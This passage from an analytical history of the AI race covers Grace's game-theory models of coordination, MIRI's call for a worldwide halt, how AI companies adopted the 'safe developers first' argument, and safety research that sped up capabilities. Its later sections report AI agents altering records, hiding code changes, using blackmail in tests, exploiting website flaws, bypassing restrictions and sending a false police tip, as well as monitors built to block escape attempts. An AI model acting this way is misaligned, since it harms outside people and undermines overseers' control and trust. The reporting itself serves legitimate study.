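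Grace also argued that coordination doesn't require a world government. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because it is bad for them. If building a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, good information about that danger might be enough to stop most of them.

To show when this holds, she compared several simple games. In an ordinary arms race, two players can each give up 1 point to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. Building is then always the better choice. She then added a chance *p* that, if anyone builds, both players lose everything, which counts as a loss of 10 points each. Building alone is now worth 9 − 20*p*, so a player whose rival holds back should build only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and staying out is worth −10, so joining in is better unless *p* is above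 90%. At Grace's figure of 50%, each player does best by copying the other.

Treating extinction as no worse than being robbed is unrealistic. If the loss from extinction is 100 instead of 10, a player whose rival holds back should build only if *p* is below about 8%. If the rival is building, the threshold stays at 90%, because the danger then exists whatever the other player does. In this game, a greater fear of extinction makes an agreement to stop much more attractive but gives a player no more reason to stop alone.

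But a player who stops building can still work on safety. In another of Grace's models, one side's safety research also makes its rival's AI safer, but only half as much as its own. She chose numbers that seemed to clearly favor racing, with a rival that ignored safety and was more likely to misuse a victory. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because making the rival's AI half safe outweighed the lost chance of winning.

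Grace expected even a short delay to be useful. One extra year adds eight billion person-years, a small share of which might go to the problem. Politics and public opinion can also change quickly, as they did when the coronavirus spread in early 2020. Yudkowsky had argued that if the leading developer held back, five others would be able to destroy the world two years later. Grace replied that regulation and public disapproval often slow a technology by much more than a year or two.

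She also responded to Byrnes, who had predicted that attempts to regulate AI research would fail because nearly everyone likes scientific progress, and that they would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace didn't see why researchers should feel betrayed by a request to be careful, since they would die too if AI caused human extinction. In her survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put that chance at 5–10%. In 2026, AI company employees appealed for help to slow down together, which supports her view.

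### MIRI's turn to a worldwide halt

MIRI reached a more drastic conclusion than Grace, making an international halt to frontier AI development its main aim in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop this development "for a very long time".

The second change came largely from the public reaction to ChatGPT. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies began to warn of extinction. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. Byrnes had described the case for building Friendly AI in almost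 the same terms.

Some staff disagreed with the new emphasis. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, thought the institute would contribute more through technical research, for example on safety standards. She expected it to have more influence on the people running AI companies than on legislation over the next one to three years.

MIRI's stated objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes nothing less will prevent disaster. It wants governments to ban large new training runs indefinitely and enforce the ban. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

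Enforcement would have to cover more than the largest data centres. If a dangerous AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power as the law allowed, but better methods halved the requirement every year, somebody could build it legally after ten years. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, restrict research into better methods, or both. Byrnes expects superintelligence to depend more on ideas than on computing power. If he is right, inspectors could eventually watch every large data centre and still miss a project that was building superintelligence.

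MIRI's leaders don't want people to give up superintelligence forever, so a halt also needs a way to end. But officials may find it hard to tell when an AI is safe enough to build. Soares suggested that researchers could meanwhile turn to copying human brains into computers or enhancing living people, where he thought the risks were much lower and success easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky now think humanity should leave alignment to enhanced successors rather than attempt it at its present level of ability.

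This is close to what Wei Dai proposed in 2011. Enhancement takes time, which a halt would provide, and a halt only helps if something useful happens before it ends. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, so they could hardly expect enhancement to arrive first without a halt. But the halt would have to last, and if it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 34% chance of surviving the 35 years in the earlier example. At 1% a year, the chance would be 70%. Byrnes understood Yudkowsky to think that a halt could gain at most another decade or two, which would be too short unless somebody found a way to enhance adults.

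Governments were not close to such a halt in early December 2026. The White House accord was voluntary, the "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi had discussed were still vague, and Amodei's proposed speed limit would limit the pace of frontier development without ending it. The ban proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is closer to what MIRI wants, but the Statement binds no government. None of these measures includes the inspections and penalties that a halt would need. The talks between Trump and Xi nevertheless weaken the old assumption that the United States and China would never discuss the problem.

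### The options compared

Partial success is more useful for a halt than for a Friendly AI project. If governments try for a fifty-year halt and get five years, they have still gained five years, but a Friendly AI that is three-quarters finished might be useless, or harmful if somebody launched it. However, people who would have benefited from a safe AI may die during a delay, and a halt that collapses may leave the least careful developers ahead, with plenty of unused chips.

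The institute's best reason for preferring its plan was that the plan needed so little cooperation. But a small group that acts without persuading the rest of the world takes the risk on everyone's behalf. The times below are rough guesses, given only where someone has made one, and they assume that each option is possible.

| Option | Time needed | Cooperation needed | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
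| Build Friendly AI first | Muehlhauser guessed 50 to 150 years without a race | One capable project | Somebody else builds an unfriendly AI first, or the project launches a flawed one |
| Enhance children | 20 to 25 years after birth, plus the time to develop the method | Scientists and parents, and regulators in at least one country | AI arrives first, possibly sooner because some of the new geniuses worked on it |
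| Copy and upgrade brains | Probably decades | One well-funded project | The research helps somebody build an unfriendly AI, or an upgraded person becomes dangerous |
| Tool AI or oracle | Possibly the shortest, if people accept a system of limited ability | One project, but every rival must accept the same limits | A rival builds an agent, or people carry out a harmful plan they couldn't check |
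| AI Nanny | Perhaps nearly as long as Friendly AI | One project, or a group of states | A faulty or oppressive system controls the world and nobody can remove it |
| Slow AI down | Could begin within months and gain years | Most leading companies and their governments | The delay is shorter than hoped, and less careful developers may catch up |
| Halt AI worldwide | Years to negotiate, then probably decades of enforcement | Every state that could host a dangerous project | Hidden projects continue or the agreement collapses, after some delay |

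## How AI companies took up the argument

Wei Dai's fifth objection to the old plan, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, is that it predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He also thought the plan made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention and money. If he is right, the plan did harm even though MIRI never built a Friendly AI.

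### From the Singularity Institute to the companies

Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to an article that Wei Dai cites. Ten years later, Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel and the institute co-hosted. In *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot because he had known Thiel for about six years and had never recommended a company before. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first big investor, though Mallaby mostly credits Thiel's partner Luke Nosek for the investment. Wei Dai tried to find out why Yudkowsky made the introduction but couldn't.

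Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". As a co-founder, Altman was in a position to know, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

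Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had thought it extraordinarily dangerous for the institute to launch a superintelligence, also helped OpenAI. He joined its board in 2017, the year Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. That grant was more than a fifth of the total donations OpenAI reportedly received, which were about $133 million.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said that they wanted to pursue their own vision of how to build powerful AI safely instead of arguing with OpenAI's leaders about theirs. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, until then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders promised to build a safe superintelligence and no other products, so that commercial pressure wouldn't affect the work. They planned to advance its abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

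Of these companies, Safe Superintelligence is the closest to the institute's old plan, with a small team trying to build superintelligence directly. The company didn't explain in its founding statement how anyone would tell whether safety was still ahead of capabilities.

### Building Friendly AI and warning about the danger

In his reply to Wei Dai, Steven Byrnes distinguished between Yudkowsky trying to build a Friendly AI and Yudkowsky loudly telling people that superintelligence would be enormously important and dangerous. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other, and Byrnes doubted that trying to build a Friendly AI had done much to speed up the race. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI at all, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

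Byrnes thought there was a better case that the publicity had brought superintelligence closer. But it had also helped create the field of alignment, and he thought people should generally hear about threats to their lives. Wei Dai had asked the institute for more publicity in 2004, so he could hardly object to publicity itself.

The known links mostly support Byrnes. Legg heard Yudkowsky speak while Yudkowsky still wanted to accelerate AI, so that talk was neither a warning nor part of the plan to build Friendly AI first. Yudkowsky could have introduced DeepMind to Thiel even if the institute had never meant to build anything. The competitor in Altman's email was Google.

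But people could copy the plan without seeing MIRI as a competitor. Along with its warning about dangerous AI, the institute spread the recommendation that careful people should build AI first. Altman made the same argument in his email. A campaign against anyone building superintelligence would also have attracted ambitious people, but it would have given them less justification for starting a company. Altman could have thought of the argument without the institute's help, though, since it is common in arms races. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had reasoned the same way.

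The evidence that the plan crowded out calls for a pause is weaker. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, Ngo (2026) recalls that hardly anyone in the field publicly criticised the AI companies before ChatGPT. Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, reread a critical post from that period and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid the field would alienate OpenAI. This shows how the hope of influencing a company can discourage people from criticising it, but it is weak evidence about MIRI, whose own plan didn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

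### The companies' version

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect what AGI does to society, because advocating safety and good policy wouldn't be enough. Anthropic makes a similar case in Claude's constitution, where it describes its own existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

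The companies share the institute's belief that somebody will build powerful AI, but they differ from it on nearly everything else:

| | The institute's plan | The companies' version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Work out a theory of safe goals, then build an AI that follows it | Train large neural networks, then test them and correct their behaviour |
| Openness | Publish some theory, keep dangerous results private and sell nothing | Sell the models and publish much of the safety research, but guard the most valuable methods |
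| Rivals | Finish first, after which the AI prevents others from building an unsafe one | Stay close to several strong rivals and try to influence them |
| Standard of proof | Launch only a design that the team can show to be safe | Release a model if tests suggest that its risks are acceptable |

In some ways the companies need to prove less. They need only believe that the world is better off with them than without them, not that the first superintelligence will settle the outcome or that a small team can solve Friendliness before anyone else builds one. They can also learn from mistakes made while their models are still too weak to do great damage, which a team planning a single launch can't do.

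However, being better than the alternative is a much lower standard than being safe, as Yudkowsky had concluded by 2003. It is also easy for a company to believe it is more careful than its competitors, but if five companies all believe they are more careful than the average of the five, at least one is wrong.

The argument also encourages imitation, because each new company gives the next founder another careless rival to worry about. The institute hoped to end the race by winning it, but a company that only wants to stay at the frontier doesn't end the race and has to remain competitive for as long as the race lasts.

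### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in its charter. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

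In the 2013 race model, a credible promise like this would reduce a team's enmity to zero, so the leader could take every precaution without fear that the team would overtake it. If all the leading companies made the same promise and trusted one another's judgement, the race would be much less dangerous.

But OpenAI kept the sole right to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Anyone who accepted that forecast and thought Anthropic was careful and slightly ahead could have argued that the condition was met. OpenAI kept competing, and it could reply that it doubted the forecast or thought it was ahead itself.

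The promise's status is now unclear. OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left the promise out of the five principles he said guided OpenAI's work. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In a June policy document, OpenAI (2026) again named the five principles as its guide. OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but it no longer presents the promise as governing its decisions.

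Altman's principles replace the charter's promise with a looser one. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. This covers more situations than the charter, since no rival has to be ahead, but it doesn't specify what would start such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason in the principles for leaving out the old promise.

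### Safety research that sped AI up

Ngo's main historical claim is that researchers who joined the companies to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more capable. Much of this work concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings and helped turn text predictors into assistants. Paul Christiano and others developed it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more intelligent than their supervisors. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, a model trained this way, people preferred a small version of it to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

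Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this because of InstructGPT's test result. Another researcher pointed out that the test probably made InstructGPT look better than it was, because its training had rewarded it for pleasing the same sort of raters. The test shows that human feedback improved the product, but not how many people would have used a slightly worse ChatGPT.

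Amodei had a safety argument for making the models larger. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". He then pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. Many of his colleagues doubted this would work, and some wanted to grow the models more gradually, according to Hao's account, which henryaj quotes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Christiano told Ngo he hadn't supported the earlier push to scale up GPT-2, so the safety researchers weren't united behind this strategy.

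The work also spread between companies. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where Hassabis and other senior scientists doubted that language alone could lead to AGI. In Mallaby's account, Irving warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis hadn't expected Sparrow's method to work, but said afterwards that a real chatbot needed it.

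In its first paper, Anthropic presented its research on a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. To study how to make such an assistant helpful, honest and harmless, Anthropic first had to build a good one. Ngo thinks that by then people were using "alignment" for work that hardly differed from making a better product.

Some researchers defended faster progress by pointing to an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or easy improvements that somebody might later exploit all at once. They hoped that using up the easy improvements early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo answers that earlier work usually lets people do more later. He also notes that people used the argument to defend faster progress on algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of what AI could do. Speeding up every input to AI would leave nothing to slow it down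 later.

Altman made the overhang argument too, saying that quick progress towards AGI would leave less unused computing power. Ngo stopped believing that Altman meant it after hearing that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

Ngo isn't certain that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out such large effects. He argues that people who keep bringing about the opposite of what they say they want shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them to account.

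### The reply from inside Anthropic

The head of Anthropic's team for supervising advanced models replied to Ngo at length, agreeing that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable. The researcher thought this was almost inevitable, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions is worse aligned and harder to sell. The researcher also defended starting with human feedback, arguing that unless people studied the simple method first, they could not tell whether a more complicated one worked because of its extra features.

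The researcher thought the present situation could easily have been worse. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in words people can read. They are also useful for tasks without a clear right answer, such as investigating another AI's behavior, and this could help with safety research. The researcher gave up the overhang argument, though, calling it bad or half-baked in retrospect.

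Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought most of this was luck. This claim is hard to test. Developers didn't choose language models because the models would write out their reasoning, but safety researchers later decided how to use that reasoning.

A researcher from a small alignment group in Prague raised a different problem. Early in 2023, before such methods were common, the group had discussed giving language models a space to write down their thoughts and connecting them to software that would make them better agents. It kept these ideas to itself because they would have made AI more capable. It got almost no credit for this and for some time had trouble raising money and keeping staff, while people who worked on such ideas elsewhere could become rich or famous. Such restraint is therefore easy to overlook when judging the field's record, and the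 people who show it tend to have less influence over what happens next.

### What being at the frontier has achieved

The strongest evidence for the companies' case is the safety research they do on models that nobody else has. Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. Its earlier tests found that leading models would use blackmail in invented scenarios, and it has since reported substantial progress in preventing this. Researchers could hardly have studied such behaviour in 2015, when models weren't capable of it.

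Progress of this kind has reassured some people who were worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Other researchers think the biggest problems are still unsolved.

Safety researchers don't always have to work for a frontier company to study its models. Outside evaluators can study them if a company or government grants access. Many experiments work on models that anyone can download, and the best of those are only some months behind the frontier. The need for frontier models is a good reason to study the ones companies build, but a weaker reason to found another company, especially one that speeds up frontier development.

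Companies that build leading models can influence rivals and lawmakers more easily than outsiders can. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. In 2025 California passed a law, which Anthropic supported, requiring the largest developers to publish such policies. When Amodei called for slowing down in September 2026, the heads of three rival companies backed him within days. They would probably have paid less attention to someone whose company didn't have a leading model.

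But companies also use their influence to resist rules, as OpenAI did when it opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024. And an organisation can be heard without building AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, has never trained a leading model.

### Commercial pressure and weaker promises

Frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and that need has changed them. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) found that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. A mission statement doesn't control what a company does, so the removal matters less than a change to OpenAI's safety tests would, but it is hard to see it as a sign of greater caution.

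OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also included an unusual clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause would have kept a very powerful AI partly outside an ordinary commercial contract. Willison (2026) traced its history and concluded that it appeared to end in April 2026.

Anthropic has weakened its promises too. In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready, because it thought pausing alone would do little good while its competitors carried on. Ngo writes that Amodei originally intended Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities but never said so publicly, so outsiders couldn't hold him to it when the company began advancing them. Ngo does give Anthropic credit for not releasing an early version of Claude to the public before ChatGPT. This gained little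 time, however, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

AI companies have kept some commitments under pressure. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, although this led to a long legal dispute with the US government. The commitments that companies have not kept are mostly those that would have required them to fall behind their rivals.

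Anthropic's report of October 2026 shows that a company committed to safety can still lose track of what its models are doing. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude exploited simple software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, a small model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report this.

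Anthropic judged these incidents less severe than earlier ones, such as those Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that watches for models trying to escape a test, blocks the attempt and alerts a person.

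The report supports both sides. Anthropic looked for the problem, published what it found and notified the agencies, and a less careful developer might have done none of this. But Anthropic made most of these changes after its models had acted on other people's systems. The main advantage of the companies' method is that they can learn from mistakes, which works only if the mistakes are small enough to survive.

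The company leaders' calls to slow down are also evidence against their original argument. If careful developers at the frontier could make AI safe by their own efforts, they wouldn't need governments or rivals to help them take more time. henryaj notes that the heads of nearly every leading laboratory now favour an agreement to slow or pause development, but dismisses a recent proposal by Hassabis as much too little and too late. Hassabis wanted a US body to assess models that companies chose to submit. A defender of the companies could answer that their position at the frontier makes their warnings credible. That would be an achievement if the warnings led to a binding agreement, but they haven't yet.

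### How AI would have developed without them

Nobody can know how AI would have developed over the past 25 years without the institute, but some of the most important advances had little to do with it. University researchers in Toronto showed in 2012 that large neural networks could recognise images far better than older programs, and a team at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Computers were also becoming cheaper, which is why Ngo rejects Hao's view that only OpenAI could have started the race to build huge language models.

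It is much less clear when somebody else would have done it. henryaj points out that hardly anyone else seemed eager to spend millions of dollars on training a single language model. Research by safety-minded people at OpenAI on how performance grows with model size made the investment look less risky. A two-year delay would have mattered if safety researchers had used it well, but nobody can tell whether they would have. They might have spent the time on theories that didn't fit the AI people later built.

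The same difficulty affects Wei Dai's claim about DeepMind. Thiel might have invested without Yudkowsky's introduction, or the founders might have found the money elsewhere a few months later. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says the company would have had no trouble raising the money without him. He is probably right about the money, but an investor is poorly placed to judge how much his support reassured safety researchers who were thinking of joining.

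Estimating the effect of one person or company at a time can also hide a large combined effect. Imagine three companies, each founded partly because its leaders believed the other two would build AI anyway. If any one of them had never existed, AI might have arrived two months later. If none of them had existed, it might have arrived three years later. Each can truthfully claim to have made only two months' difference, but those claims add up to six months, which leaves two and a half years unaccounted for. Ngo similarly argues that when safety researchers excused their work on language models by saying someone else would build them, that someone else was often another safety researcher with the same excuse.

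Even a good estimate of how much the companies sped AI up wouldn't show whether they helped. Suppose the yearly chance of an unfriendly AI is 5% and Friendly AI will take 20 years. The timing model used earlier then gives a 37% chance of success. Now suppose the companies' work raises the yearly chance of an unfriendly AI to 6%. If it also cuts the time needed for Friendly AI to 16 years, the chance of success rises to 38%, but if it cuts the time only to 17 years, the chance falls to 36%. That one-year difference determines whether the companies helped, and nobody knows even to within a decade how long Friendly AI will take.

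People still have to decide whether to fund or join such companies. Ngo advises them to act as though they were choosing for everyone in a similar position, since others will copy them or reason the same way. Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He thought its activities increased the risk to humanity, didn't want to seem to approve of its plans, and feared that owning part of the company would bias what he thought and said about it.
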